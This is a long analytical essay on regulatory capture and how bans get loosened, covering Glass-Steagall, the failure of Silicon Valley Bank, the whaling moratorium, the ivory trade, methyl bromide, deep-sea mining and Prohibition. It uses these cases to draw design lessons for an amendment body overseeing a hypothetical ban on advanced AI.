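Section 20 of the act forbade banks from having an affiliate "engaged principally" in dealing in securities or underwriting them (buying them from the issuer to resell). The act did not specify how much of this business counted as "principally". In 1987 the Federal Reserve (the Fed), the central bank and a bank supervisor, first interpreted the phrase as allowing an affiliate to earn up to 5% of its revenue from securities that banks themselves could not handle. The Fed then raised the limit twice.

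The limit was a percentage of total revenue, including the restricted revenue itself, so the dollar amount allowed grew faster than the percentage. The table assumes an affiliate that earns $900 million from government bonds and other permitted business.

| Starting in | Limit | Forbidden business allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 1987 | 5% | $47 million |
| 1989 | 10% | $100 million |
| March 1997 | 25% | $300 million |

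The affiliate could also raise its own allowance by trading more government bonds.

The Federal Reserve's *Revenue Limit on Bank-Ineligible Activities of Subsidiaries of Bank Holding Companies* (1996) explains the last step. In 1987 banks wanted "principally" to mean an affiliate's largest activity, which would have allowed nearly 50% of revenue. The Fed chose a stricter meaning and set the limit at 10%. In 1996 it kept the stricter meaning but decided that 25% now satisfied it. It cited nine years of experience supervising the affiliates. It also said that underwriting shares earned higher fees than the business it had first allowed, so revenue overstated how much share underwriting the affiliates did.

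Of the 42 comments the Fed received, 34 supported the change. Several banks asked for a higher limit, generally 49%. Securities firms, which the ban protected from competition, generally opposed the change. Their trade association had already challenged the Fed in court and lost, and now seven of its members wrote to disagree with the association. Stigler's theory predicts that a concentrated interest like the securities industry will tend to get the rules it wants, but in this case the industry was divided.

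Congress, meanwhile, kept refusing to change the law. A history by the FDIC, the agency that insures bank deposits, describes a 1987 bill that would at first have given banks new powers but in the end temporarily forbade regulators to grant them. Another attempt at repeal failed in 1991. According to the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco's *Cracking the Glass-Steagall Barriers*, the most active affiliates were close to the 10% limit by the mid-1990s, and the Fed proposed easing the rules after Congress had again failed to repeal the act. Technical revisions gave bankers much of what they wanted without a formal amendment.

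The Fed had attached safeguards to its early permissions. FindLaw's *Removal of Three Section 20 Firewalls Enhances Opportunities for One-stop Shopping* counts 28 "firewalls" between a bank and its affiliate, such as limits on lending to the affiliate's customers. The Fed tightened them in 1989, when it let affiliates handle corporate bonds and shares, but relaxed them in the late 1990s along with the revenue limit. An amendment body might likewise grant an exemption because its conditions are strict, and builders could then press to have those conditions loosened.

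The banks kept pressing Congress for wider reform, although the securities firms had warned that a 25% limit would leave banks little reason to do so. In 1998 Citicorp, a bank, merged with Travelers, which owned an insurer and a securities firm. The merged company would have had to sell its insurance business within five years unless Congress changed the law, which it did by large majorities in November 1999. In *Regulatory Cycles*, Dagher (2018) attributes the repeal partly to industry pressure, but also to new technology and the good results of the Fed's experiment.

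It is hard to show that this loosening was premature. The Fed cited research finding that securities underwritten by banks' affiliates in the 1920s performed better than those underwritten by independent firms. Bear Stearns and Lehman Brothers, which collapsed in the 2008 crisis, were investment banks that could have operated in much the same way under the 1933 law. Economists still disagree about how much the repeal contributed to the crisis.

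### Lenders that lobbied

The mortgage lending before that crisis provides evidence about many firms. *A Fistful of Dollars* (Igan, Mishra and Tressel, 2011) matched financial companies' lobbying reports to federal records covering about 90% of American mortgage lending. It separated lobbying on mortgage rules from lobbying on other financial subjects. The matched lenders spent roughly half a billion dollars lobbying on mortgage rules between 1999 and 2006.

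In Igan and colleagues' data, the average mortgage was 1.97 times the borrower's yearly income. Loans from lenders that lobbied on mortgage rules were larger than other lenders' loans in the same city and year by about 0.15 times income, or 8%. When lenders lobbied more, they expanded faster and sold a growing share of their loans to investors, which gave them less reason to check whether borrowers could repay. By 2008, more borrowers were behind on their payments in areas where the lobbying lenders had grown fastest. These lenders' shares did unusually badly when Lehman collapsed and unusually well when the government announced its bailout, and the lenders were more likely to receive bailout money.

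Two checks link the pattern to mortgage rules in particular. Lobbying on other financial subjects was not associated with larger loans. And when a state passed a law against predatory lending, loan sizes fell more at the lenders that lobbied most, so these lenders had probably been lending in ways the law now restricted.

However, Igan and colleagues warn against concluding that lobbying caused the risky loans. Lenders that already planned to take risks had the most to gain from lax rules, so their plans may have led them to lobby. Some lenders may also have believed that house prices would keep rising. The study does not show that lobbying changed the law either. Between 1999 and 2006, 93% of bills to tighten regulation failed, but so did about 95% of all bills in Congress. Status quo bias helped the lenders, because the stricter rules they opposed did not yet exist.

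Lobbying would have helped a regulator identify the riskiest lenders even if it had achieved nothing. An amendment body could likewise start its inspections with the builders that lobbied hardest for a higher threshold.

### Anger after a crash, inattention in a boom

Coffee (2018), in *The retreat from systemic risk regulation*, describes a "regulatory sine curve". A crisis makes voters angry enough to overcome the financial industry, and legislators pass strict laws. Attention then moves elsewhere, and the industry quietly lobbies to undo the laws. Coffee argued in an earlier article, summarised in the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *The Political Economy of Dodd-Frank* (2012), that political entrepreneurs like those Wilson described organise scattered investors after a crisis, but that doing so is worth their while only for a time.

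Coffee traces the pattern back to the South Sea Bubble of 1720, a boom in British shares that ended in a crash. The Bubble Act of that year banned new joint-stock companies unless they had official permission, and lasted about a century. But Parliament passed it months before the crash, and the South Sea Company supported it to keep out competitors. Coffee's oldest example therefore looks at least as much like entry-barrier capture as like a response to public anger.

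Coffee's more recent examples fit better. The banking and securities laws of the 1930s survived largely intact for about fifty years, whereas the industry began to undo the reforms of 2010 within a few years. Coffee suggests that the public never understood the later reforms. People hated bailouts but didn't care about the size at which a bank should face stricter rules. A ban on superintelligence might be easy to explain, but a limit of 10^24 FLOP would be as obscure as any banking threshold.

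Coffee describes an exception to what he calls the inevitable advantage of better-organised groups. The European Union was slower than the United States to reform its banking rules after 2008, but by 2018 it had not retreated as the United States had. No single party or leader controls the EU, so a lobbyist who wins over the French government has not won over the other governments. An amendment body with many independent members might resist lobbying for the same reason. This protection has limits. The EU has since postponed new rules on banks' trading risks, partly because it feared that American banks would face weaker ones.

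Dagher, an economist at the International Monetary Fund, compared ten booms and crashes, from the South Sea Bubble to the Spanish housing crash of 2008. In nearly all of them, governments relaxed rules or supervision as the boom grew and tightened them after the crash. Governments often subsidised credit as well, because voters liked cheap loans. In Spain, regional politicians controlled savings banks that lent heavily to property developers, so the industry did not need to persuade them to favour looser rules.

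Sweden in the early 1990s fits the pattern least. Its government removed old controls on banks without letting supervision weaken, which Dagher credits to good governance and low corruption, but Sweden still had a banking crisis. Because Dagher picked famous crashes, he cannot say how often governments loosen financial rules without a crash following.

*Regulatory Cycles* (Almasi, Dagher and Prato, 2022) also presents a model in which rules can loosen without capture. In the model, capable politicians take risks with regulation to show voters their ability, so rules loosen and tighten more than they should. If politicians treated a technology ban this way, keeping lobbyists out of the amendment body would not be enough to protect the ban.

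### From the 2010 reforms to Silicon Valley Bank

The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 was the main American response to the crisis. It imposed stricter supervision on banks with more than $50 billion in assets, including stress tests, which estimate whether a bank would survive a severe recession. It also required regulators to write 390 further rules, and they had finished only 267 by the end of 2015. The delay gave banks time to lobby. Regulators drafted limits on bonuses that reward risk-taking in 2011 and again in 2016, but had adopted neither version when the Trump administration shelved the project.

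Mid-sized banks wanted Congress to raise the $50 billion threshold. In 2015 Greg Becker, the head of Silicon Valley Bank (SVB), asked a Senate committee to raise it, arguing that banks like his did not threaten the financial system. SVB, whose customers were mainly technology start-ups and their investors, had about $40 billion in assets and was growing fast. Many people with no stake in SVB agreed that the threshold was too low. Barney Frank, one of the two legislators the act is named after, had wanted a higher one before he joined the board of another mid-sized lender, Signature Bank, in 2015.

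In May 2018 Congress raised the threshold from $50 billion to $250 billion. The bill passed the Senate 67 to 31, with 17 votes from the Democratic caucus. Coffee accepted that $50 billion had probably been too low, but thought $250 billion might be too high. He pointed out that Countrywide, the largest lender of the risky mortgages that set off the 2008 crisis, would have fallen between the two thresholds.

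The law allowed the Fed to keep stricter rules for banks with more than $100 billion in assets. In 2019 the Fed instead reduced many requirements for banks of that size, a policy it called "tailoring". Congress had begun the loosening and the Fed extended it through technical revision, the reverse of the order in which the 1933 separation was loosened.

The Federal Reserve's *Key Takeaways*, a summary of its review of SVB's failure, describes what came next. SVB grew from $71 billion in assets in 2019 to over $211 billion in 2021. It removed some of its protection against rising interest rates, and its long-term bonds lost value when rates rose in 2022. On 8 March 2023 it announced that it had sold securities and needed new capital. Depositors withdrew more than $40 billion the next day, and managers expected to lose another $100 billion the day after, for a total of about four fifths of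 the bank's deposits. California's regulator closed SVB on 10 March, and Signature Bank failed two days later. The government protected every depositor, which cost the deposit insurance fund about $20 billion for SVB alone.

### Whether looser rules sank the bank

The Fed's review blamed SVB's managers first, but also blamed the Fed itself. In their 2020, 2021 and 2022 examinations, supervisors noticed weaknesses in how SVB managed interest rate risk, but they issued no formal finding until November 2022. According to the review, the changes that followed the 2018 law had lowered SVB's capital and liquidity requirements and put a heavier burden of proof on supervisors. Michael Barr, who led the review, wrote in its introductory letter that supervisors had kept gathering evidence while the weaknesses were "clear and growing" (Federal Reserve (2023)).

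The review conceded that stricter requirements might not have saved the bank. The law firm Davis Polk pointed to a separate report by the Fed's inspector general, which was more critical of supervisory staff. By the firm's reading, the inspector general blamed tailoring for weak supervision only during the period when SVB had between $50 billion and $100 billion in assets. Signature Bank's main federal supervisor, the FDIC, attributed its own slow response to a staff shortage, according to Bloomberg Law's *Fed Seeks Stronger Bank Rules While Detailing Oversight Lapses* (2023).

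Both sides had an interest in the conclusions they reached. Barr was criticising a policy that his predecessor had introduced, and Davis Polk's clients include large banks. But their findings are compatible. Capital rules could do little once most depositors wanted their money on the same day. A stress test or an early order to reduce interest-rate risk would have had to take effect at least a year earlier, when SVB was still growing and its supervisors rated its management satisfactory.

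The 2018 law meets part of Carpenter and Moss's test for capture, because mid-sized banks openly asked for a higher threshold and got it. It is much less clear that Congress would have kept the old threshold without their lobbying. Banks may have had more influence on how far Congress raised the threshold than on its decision to raise it.

### The capital rules of 2025 and 2026

After SVB failed, Barr promised to reconsider the rules for banks with more than $100 billion, and analysts told VOA that tighter regulation was now more likely. In July 2023 the Fed and two other agencies proposed requiring these banks to have about 16% more capital, meaning money from shareholders that can absorb losses. The banks argued that this would make loans more expensive, and they ran a large campaign against the plan, including television advertisements during American football games. In September 2024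 Barr offered to cut the increase for the biggest banks by about half, but the agencies had adopted neither version when Donald Trump returned to office.

Barr gave up his supervisory post in February 2025. In November 2025, under his successor, Michelle Bowman, regulators loosened a different rule, which sets minimum capital for the largest banking companies regardless of how risky their assets are. The change took effect in April 2026 and let those companies' banking subsidiaries operate with over $200 billion less capital, although it reduced the requirement for the companies as a whole by less than 2%. Supporters gave a plausible public reason for the change, saying that the old rule had discouraged banks from holding safe government bonds.

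Three years after the bank failures of 2023, the main proposal to raise capital requirements had not been adopted, and the largest banks faced a looser rule than before. This may be partly because the damage was small. Dagher finds that governments tighten regulation more after banking crises that cost the public more. Depositors at SVB lost nothing, and other banks paid to refill the insurance fund. A near miss with a banned technology might similarly frighten experts without changing any votes.

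### Regulators who think like bankers

Kwak's chapter in *Preventing Regulatory Capture* explains how officials can come to share an industry's outlook, a process called cultural capture. He argues that regulators more readily accept views from people they see as part of their own group, people of higher status, and people they know. These influences matter most when a question is technical and the evidence could support either answer, because officials then have to rely on somebody's judgment.

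The debate over derivatives, contracts whose value depends on another asset, may be an example. In the late 1990s Brooksley Born, who ran the agency that regulated some of them, wanted to examine the risks of derivatives that banks traded privately. Treasury Secretary Robert Rubin, Fed chairman Alan Greenspan and the head of the securities regulator all opposed her. In 2000 Congress exempted most of this market from her former agency's control, and Greenspan was among those who later saw the law as a cause of the crisis. Rubin had worked at the investment bank Goldman Sachs for 26 years, so Kwak's account fits him well. Greenspan had believed in free markets long before he ran the Fed, and may have reached the same view without bankers' influence.

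In *Ideas, Learning, and Reputation*, James (2022) compares American regulation of banks and of asset managers between 2008 and 2018. He argues that how strict the regulation was depended on regulators' ideas about what regulation is for and on their concern for their reputations. This supports the view that beliefs matter, but regulators can acquire those beliefs from economists or politicians as well as from the industry.

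An agency's habits can also survive a crisis. In 2009 the New York Fed asked the finance professor David Beim why its supervisors had missed so much. He described staff who deferred to banks and worked slowly towards consensus. The Federal Reserve changed its oversight of the largest banks after the financial crisis, but in its review of SVB it again found supervisors who had waited for agreement and more evidence. An amendment body could pay some of its experts to argue against every proposed loosening, so that disagreement wouldn't depend on individual courage.

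### Moving between regulator and industry

Many bank supervisors later work for banks, and some worked for banks before. Until the day SVB failed, Becker was a director of the San Francisco Fed, whose staff supervised the bank. Directors of regional Fed banks take no part in supervision, and the review did not suggest that he had influenced it.

Several studies give little support to the idea that supervisors go easy on banks in the hope of getting jobs in the industry. David Lucca, Amit Seru and Francesco Trebbi (2014) traced supervisors' careers through online profiles and found that more of them left for the industry when enforcement was strict. Banks may have been hiring people who could help them comply. Sumit Agarwal and colleagues (2014) studied banks that state and federal supervisors took turns examining. The federal supervisors were almost twice as likely to lower a bank's rating,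 but the prospect of industry jobs did not seem to explain the state supervisors' leniency.

Studies of individual decisions are more worrying. Jess Cornaggia, Kimberly Cornaggia and Han Xia (2016) found that analysts at credit-rating agencies gave more generous ratings to companies that later hired them. Haris Tabakovic and Thomas Wollmann (2018) found that American patent examiners granted more patents to firms that later employed them. Neither group supervised banks. Their results are still compatible with the findings on supervisors, because officials may impress a whole industry by being rigorous but can also improve their chances of a job at one firm by doing it a favour. For an amendment body, the greatest danger would be an expert who judged a single builder's application while hoping to work for that builder.

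Cooling-off periods make officials wait before they take jobs at firms they have regulated. Since 2005, senior American bank examiners have had to wait a year before working for a bank they recently examined. If a job paid an extra $300,000 a year for ten years, a one-year wait would reduce the total extra pay from $3 million to $2.7 million, leaving 90% of the financial incentive. A five-year wait would halve it, but might discourage experts from joining the regulator.

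Joseph Kalmenovitz, Siddharth Vij and Kairong Xiao studied a wider restriction, which applies to American officials only if their salaries exceed a certain level. They found an unusual number of salaries just below that level, which suggests that some officials give up pay rises to stay exempt. Cooling-off periods therefore affect behaviour, but officials can avoid a rule with a sharp cutoff by staying on the exempt side of it. A ban on officials working for builders whose applications they had judged would be harder to avoid, and would leave most other jobs open to them.

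### When a crisis comes too late to help

Societies can survive a cycle in which banking rules are loosest just before a disaster, because they can tighten the rules afterward. If the first disaster were irreversible, angry voters would restore strict rules too late, so the amendment body would have to resist pressure to loosen the rules during the long calm beforehand.

A calm period can mislead people even if nobody lobbies them. Aizenman's *Financial Crisis and the Paradox of Under and Overregulation* presents a model in which people judge the danger of a financial crisis from experience, and each quiet spell reduces the amount of regulation that a majority supports. Suppose voters think it equally likely that a technology in free use would cause a disaster in 10% of years or in 1%. After 20 years of free use without a disaster, they should lower the probability they give to the 10% rate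 from 50% to 13%. But if an AI guardian had stopped everyone from using the technology, those 20 years would have been quiet at either rate, so the probability should still be 50%. Voters who overlooked this would support loosening the ban too early because of a safety record that the ban itself had produced.

Some banking rules are designed to tighten in good times. Before 2008, Spain's central bank made lenders set aside more money against future losses while credit was booming. Dagher judges that this cushioned the early part of the crash but was too weak to prevent a crisis. American regulators can also demand extra capital during a boom, but they have to decide to do so while bankers and borrowers are happy, and through the end of 2025 they had never done it. A technology ban could instead lower its training threshold every year by a fixed formula as algorithms improved, unless the amendment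 body voted to stop. Builders would then have to win a vote to keep the limit where it was.

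## Case histories: bans with a formal procedure for lifting them

Congress could end the separation of commercial and investment banking by an ordinary majority, but some bans are harder to lift. These bans are the closest real cases to an AI guardian with an amendment body, because each is already in force, a group has the authority to lift it, and some people would profit if the group did. The longest such contest is over whaling.

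### The whaling moratorium

The International Whaling Commission (IWC) sets catch limits for the states that have joined the 1946 whaling convention. The convention (Overheid.nl, *Verdrag tot regeling van de walvisvangst, Washington, 02-12-1946*, 1946) gives each member one vote. Most questions need a simple majority, but changing a catch limit needs three quarters of the members voting.

In July 1982 the commission set every commercial limit at zero, starting with the 1985–86 season. The vote was 25 to 7 with 5 abstentions, according to a hearing of the U.S. Congress (1982). Abstentions don't count, so the moratorium passed with one vote more than the 24 it needed.

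The commission began as a group of whaling nations. Dippel (2015), in *Foreign Aid and Voting in International Organizations*, describes how wealthy countries with no whaling industry joined between 1976 and 1982. Their votes, together with a change of attitude among older members, gave opponents of whaling the three-quarters majority they needed. The three-quarters rule had not protected the whaling nations because their opponents could bring in new voters.

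The 1982 whaling moratorium included a commitment to a scientific review by 1990 but had no end date. A committee of the Parliament of Australia explained in 2006 that the zero catch limits carry over each year unless three quarters of voting members agree to lift them. Status quo bias, which helped whalers until 1982, has worked against them since.

Japan, Norway and Iceland wanted to resume commercial whaling, though little money was at stake. Miller and Dolsak (2007), in *Issue Linkages in International Environmental Policy*, call whaling marginal to Japan's economy, though it has cultural and emotional value there. Even so, Japan tried to influence the International Whaling Commission for more than thirty years.

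### Aid and votes

Dominica's vote in the International Whaling Commission (IWC) counts as much as that of the United States, and any country can join for a modest fee. Membership grew from 40 to 70 between 1991 and 2006. There were landlocked countries on both sides: Mongolia and Mali supported Japan, and Switzerland and Luxembourg opposed it. By 2005 Japan could count on 25 members that received foreign aid, about 65% of the aid recipients in the commission.

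Critics accused Japan of buying votes. In 2000 Atherton Martin, who had just resigned as a minister in Dominica, claimed that Japan was paying the country's IWC dues. Both governments denied that aid influenced the vote, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Money, influence and the future of the world's whales*. Two years later, a Japanese official pointed out that India, which opposed whaling, received 187 times as much Japanese aid as St Vincent and the Grenadines, which supported it (Scoop's *False Vote Buying Allegations* (2002)). But India had about 10,000 times as many people, so St Vincent received roughly fifty times as much per person.

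Dippel tested the accusation by following each country's aid before and after it joined the pro-whaling bloc. He compared aid from Japan with aid from the three main anti-whaling donors, the United States, Britain and France. Japanese aid rose by about $9 a person in the year after a country joined and by another $9 the year after that, and it stayed at the higher level. Japan's average aid across all recipients was only about $7 a person. Aid from the other three donors fell by about $19. If the country had simply become better at attracting aid, all four donors should have given it more.

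The rise in Japanese aid began only after countries had joined, as one would expect if the aid were a reward. The fall in aid from the anti-whaling donors began earlier, so some countries may have turned to Japan because they were already losing other support. Dippel cannot say how much of the later fall was punishment. He also reran the analysis by Miller and Dolsak, who had compared the votes of 26 developing countries with their Japanese aid between 1999 and 2004. Their result disappeared once he compared each country with its own past.

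Much of Dippel's finding comes from small Caribbean islands. For Dominica, with about 70,000 people, $18 a person comes to $1.3 million a year. An amendment body with one vote per state would be similarly cheap to influence if its rules let a majority of small, poor states decide.

Countries could also have sold their votes to buyers other than Japan. In 2010 reporters from the *Sunday Times* of London posed as agents of a Swiss billionaire who wanted votes against whaling, and secretly filmed officials from six developing countries negotiating a price (Jamaica Observer's *Japanese vote buying the buzz of whaling meet* (2010)).

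### A majority of one

At its 2006 meeting in St Kitts and Nevis, the International Whaling Commission (IWC) passed a declaration that the moratorium on commercial whaling was "no longer necessary". According to the declaration, *Resolution 2006-1* (2006), the commission had imposed the ban without advice from its Scientific Committee and had meant it to be temporary. The declaration passed by 33 votes to 32, with one abstention, and was not binding (IISD, 2006). It was the pro-whaling side's first victory in two decades. The head of whaling at Japan's Fisheries Agency warned against exaggerating its effect, according to The Japan Times' *Japan gets pro-whaling resolution at IWC*.

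He was right to be cautious. Lifting the moratorium required three quarters of the vote, which meant 49 of the 65 countries voting, 16 more than Japan had. Dippel's records show ten aid recipients that mostly voted against Japan that year. If aid had won over all ten, Japan would have had 43 votes, or 66%. The remaining opponents were rich countries that did not need its money. Recruiting new members would have been harder still, because Japan would have needed 63 new supporters, plus three more for every new opponent.

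The threshold therefore held largely because more than a quarter of the members wanted nothing that Japan could offer. A three-quarters rule would be weaker in an amendment body whose members all depended on the same builder's investment or products.

Japan also proposed at every commission meeting from 2001 to 2006 that votes be held by secret ballot. Japan was accused of buying votes, and secret ballots would have kept it from checking that its allies had kept their side of a bargain. Dippel suggests that secrecy would still have been worthwhile for Japan, because a poll had found little public support for whaling in most of the countries that voted for it. Their governments could have sided with Japan without answering to their own people. An amendment body must also choose between open and secret voting, and Japan's preference is some evidence that open voting restrains governments more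 than it helps those who pay them.

In 2018 Japan proposed that the International Whaling Commission allow hunting of abundant whale species and make future limits easier to change. The proposal lost 41 to 27. Support for Japan's side had fallen from 51% of the votes in 2006 to 40%, so persistence had not brought it closer to lifting the ban.

The high threshold may also have kept the ban in place after part of its justification had gone. By the early 1990s the Scientific Committee had worked out a method for setting catches that would not endanger a population. When the commission declined to adopt it in 1993, the committee's chairman, Philip Hammond, resigned in protest. The commission accepted the method in principle a year later but never used it. Some populations of minke whale could probably have survived limited hunting. But many people who accept the science still think it wrong to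 kill whales, so whether it would have been premature to lift the ban for those populations depends on what the ban is for.

### Ways round the moratorium

While it was losing votes, Japan was also catching whales under research permits. The convention lets any government issue permits to kill as many whales as it chooses for research, and requires the whalers to use the carcasses. Japan began a research programme in the Antarctic in 1987 and sold the meat. In 2005 a non-binding vote went 30 to 27 against its plans to double the catch, but Japan vowed to carry on (The Japan Times' *Japan bought whaling votes*). The International Court of Justice ruled in 2014 that the Antarctic programme was not for purposes of scientific research. Japan stopped for one season, then started a new programme with a smaller catch. Altogether it killed more than 15,000 whales under its own permits.

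Other countries used the convention's objection procedure, under which a government that objects to a new limit within 90 days is not bound by it. Norway objected to the moratorium, resumed commercial whaling in 1993 and sets its own limits. Iceland had not objected in time, so it left the commission in 1992 and rejoined ten years later with a reservation that exempted it from the moratorium. In 2006 Brazil was still protesting that Iceland was not a legitimate member, according to OrcaLab's *Back to the dark ages* (2006).

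Japan had objected too, but withdrew its objection in the 1980s after the United States threatened to bar Japan's fishing fleet from American waters. Dippel cites similar pressure, including possible trade restrictions, to explain why Japan then stayed in the commission, which it could have left at any time.

By 2018 the United States had long since closed its waters to foreign fishing fleets anyway, and Japan had just lost another vote at the International Whaling Commission. Japan announced its withdrawal from the commission that December, left on 30 June 2019, and resumed commercial whaling in its own waters the next day. It also gave up hunting in the Antarctic. Although the ban no longer applied to it, Japan set a limit of 383 whales for 2020, fewer than the 640 or so it had been taking each year under research permits.

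The text of the commercial whaling moratorium has not changed since it took effect in 1986. The high voting threshold for lifting the ban kept Japan from overturning it for 33 years, but could not keep Japan from leaving the International Whaling Commission. An AI that enforced the ban would prevent whaling even by countries that had objected to it or withdrawn. It would also prevent whaling under research permits, unless the rules let governments issue their own permits.

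We don't know how the commission would have voted if Japan had had no alternative. Research permits supplied its whalers with hundreds of animals a year, so losing a vote did them little harm. Without permits or the option to leave, Japan might have offered far more aid, or trade concessions to rich countries. The three-quarters majority requirement was enough to keep the ban in place under moderate pressure, but a ban on a very profitable technology would face much more.

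### Ivory

In 1989 the parties to the Convention on International Trade in Endangered Species (CITES) banned international trade in ivory, because poachers had killed about half of Africa's elephants in a decade. Loosening the ban requires a two-thirds majority of the parties voting. CITES also lets a country exempt itself by entering a reservation, and several southern African states with healthy herds did so. The reservations gained them nothing. Unlike whalers, who could sell to customers at home, ivory exporters needed foreign buyers, and Japan, the European countries and the United States had accepted the ban and would not buy.

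Botswana, Namibia and Zimbabwe had to ask for permission to sell their stores of ivory, which came from elephants that had died naturally or that officials had shot. They argued that selling it would pay for conservation. In 1997, seven years after the ban on international ivory trade took effect, they won the two-thirds vote needed for a single sale, and Japanese traders bought about 50 tonnes in 1999. A second sale in 2008, which added South Africa as a seller and China as a buyer, disposed of about 100 tonnes. Each sale had a fixed quantity, approved buyers and money set aside for elephants.

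These limits may not have contained the effects. The economists Solomon Hsiang and Nitin Sekar estimated in 2016 that illegal ivory production rose by about two thirds when the parties announced the second sale, perhaps because legal ivory made smuggled ivory easier to disguise and revived demand in China. Other researchers dispute their statistics, and China was growing richer at the time. An AI guardian would stop smuggling, but a single permitted project could still revive an industry by training engineers and attracting investors who would want another project.

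The parties have since become much less willing to approve sales. In 2019 they rejected a request from southern African governments for further sales by 101 votes to 23. The request needed a two-thirds majority, but it would have failed even under a simple majority rule.

### Exemptions that expire

Farmers used methyl bromide to kill pests in soil before planting strawberries and tomatoes. It destroys the ozone layer, so the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that protects the layer, required rich countries to stop using it by 2005. American growers lobbied against the deadline, and in 1998 they persuaded Congress to drop an earlier U.S. deadline of 2001.

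The treaty allowed exemptions for "critical uses" for which growers had no practical substitute. A government had to apply on its growers' behalf, a technical committee checked the evidence, and the parties decided how many tonnes to allow for a given year. The United States asked for so much that the parties held a special meeting in 2004. It received about 9,550 tonnes for 2005, or 37% of what it had used in 1991. The sociologist Brian Gareau complains in *From Precaution to Profit* (2013) that the parties gave too much weight to the growers' possible losses.

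But the permissions expired each year, and the growers had to prove their case again. This became harder as farmers adopted other chemicals and methods. The American exemption shrank to about 235 tonnes in 2016, and the US government then stopped applying for one.

The protocol also exempts methyl bromide used to kill pests in traded goods, such as grain and timber, with no limit and no end date. Worldwide use under this exemption has stayed at around 10,000 tonnes a year for two decades. Part of the difference is practical, because many importing countries insist on fumigation and strawberry farmers have more alternatives. However, exporters have also had much less reason to look for a substitute, since they do not have to apply for permission.

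### Deep-sea mining

Nodules containing nickel, cobalt, copper and manganese lie on the Pacific floor between Hawaii and Mexico. The Law of the Sea Convention reserves seabed minerals outside national waters for humanity as a whole, and the International Seabed Authority (ISA) decides who may extract them. The ISA has issued exploration contracts since 2001 but has not finished its rules for mining, and until it does, the arrangement works much like a ban.

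The ISA's Council of 36 states adopts mining rules by consensus, so a single member can hold them up. But an application recommended by the ISA's technical commission passes unless two thirds of the members voting reject it. If all 36 voted, 13 could approve an application against the wishes of the other 23. Campaigners against mining therefore have a strong position now, but it would become weak once the rules were adopted.

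The Metals Company, a Canadian firm, first tried to hurry the Council. Nauru, a Pacific island state with about 12,000 people, sponsors one of its subsidiaries. In 2021 Nauru invoked a clause that gave the ISA two years to complete the rules, but the ISA missed the deadline. By July 2026, 46 countries wanted a moratorium or a pause, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 13–31 July 2026* (2026). Talks will continue into 2027 (Research Institute for Sustainability's *How to Govern the Deep Ocean?* (2026)).

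In March 2025 The Metals Company announced that it would apply to the United States instead. The United States never joined the Law of the Sea Convention, and a 1980 law allows its government to license mining in international waters. Congress intended that law as a stopgap until there was a treaty. In April 2025 President Trump ordered officials to speed up these licences. The company could set up a subsidiary in a country outside the treaty, so it did not have to persuade any government to withdraw.

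Legal 500's *Analyzing The Legal Landscape Since Trump’s 2025 Deep Sea Mining Executive Order* (2026) reports that in January 2026 the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), which issues the licences, let companies apply for exploration and mining together. The Metals Company applied the next day and raised the area it wanted to mine from 25,000 to 65,000 square kilometres. Its own subsidiaries hold contracts from the International Seabed Authority (ISA) for part of that area.

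Other companies have followed. Alberts and Alegría found in *US Deep-Sea Mining Claim Areas Rival ISA Licenses in Size* that American applications and licences in this part of the Pacific already cover about half as much seabed as the ISA's contracts. Most of the applications date from the past year and a half, whereas the ISA has been issuing contracts for 25 years.

NOAA has not approved any commercial mining. It has certified a separate exploration application from The Metals Company, which means it considers the firm qualified and its plans adequate. Conservation groups sued over this certification in September (Center for Biological Diversity's *Lawsuit Challenges Trump Administration Greenlighting of International Deep-Sea Mining Exploration Permit* (2026)). In November the company said that NOAA expected to decide on the combined application by mid-December, and its shares rose 13%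 that morning (Marine Technology News' *The Metals Company Hopes for US Seabed Mining Permit Decision Next Month* (2026)). That decision covers only certification. An environmental review would come next, according to PJ Media's *Trump Put Seabed Mining on the Fast Track* (2026).

The United States has also begun leasing the seabed in its own waters, where it needs no international permission. In November it sold exploration rights to 31 million acres off American Samoa for $6 million, although the territory's governor had called mining premature. Any extraction would require further approvals (Mother Jones' *Trump administration sells first deep-sea mining leases for 19 cents an acre* (2026)).

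The Metals Company has kept its place in the international system. The ISA began an inquiry into whether the company's subsidiaries had broken their contracts by supporting the American application, as A&O Shearman's *Deep Sea Mining In 2026* (2026) reports, and the subsidiaries took the ISA to an international tribunal over its procedure. The Council nevertheless extended three exploration contracts in July 2026. Ekolist.cz's *Greenpeace* says one belonged to the company's Nauru subsidiary and calls the extension a reward for disrespecting international law. Mining companies also received provisional observer status at the same session, according to blue News' *Deep-sea mining* (2026).

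Neither decision is clear evidence of capture. Environmental groups already attend as observers. And the Centre for International Law's *1994 Agreement Relating to the Implementation of Part XI* (1994) requires the ISA to extend a contract if circumstances beyond the holder's control, or poor economic conditions, have kept it from moving on to mining despite an honest effort. The contracts nominally expire after 15 years, but a rule that makes extension the normal result protects the holder much better than the Montreal Protocol protected strawberry growers.

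Leaving may help the company less than it hopes. It has talked of processing its nodules overseas, and most countries with suitable plants belong to the Law of the Sea Convention. If they refused the cargo, the company would be like an ivory exporter with nobody to sell to.

### The repeal of Prohibition

The Eighteenth Amendment to the United States Constitution banned the manufacture and sale of alcoholic drinks from January 1920. Repeal needed the support of two thirds of each house of Congress and three quarters of the states, so 13 of the 48 states could block it. In 1930 Senator Morris Sheppard, who had helped write the amendment, said that repeal was as likely as a hummingbird flying to Mars with the Washington Monument tied to its tail, but the amendment was repealed in 1933.

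From the mid-1920s Pierre du Pont, his brothers and their business associate John Raskob, all very rich men, were the main financial backers of the Association Against the Prohibition Amendment, which campaigned for repeal. They disliked the expansion of federal power, and they hoped that a tax on alcohol would replace much of the income tax. Raskob became chairman of the Democratic Party in 1928 and pushed it towards repeal. David Kyvig, in *Repealing National Prohibition* (1979), gives this organised effort much of the credit for repeal.

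The campaign also had plenty of public support. Pauline Sabin, a prominent Republican, founded a women's organisation for repeal that claimed more than a million members. Gangsters had grown rich from illegal alcohol, and the Depression made the jobs and taxes from a legal trade attractive. In 1933 voters elected delegates to the state conventions that would decide the question, and about 73% of voters backed repeal. Du Pont's money may have brought the vote forward, but the result is hard to call capture given that level of support. The donors did not get their tax cut either, and the top rate of income tax was 79% by 1936.

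Beer became legal before the constitution changed. The amendment banned "intoxicating" drinks without defining them, and Congress had set the limit at 0.5% alcohol. In March 1933 it raised the limit to 3.2% by an ordinary majority, and breweries were selling beer within weeks. Repealing the ban required three quarters of the states, but its scope depended on a limit that Congress could change by itself, much as in the draft AI treaty.

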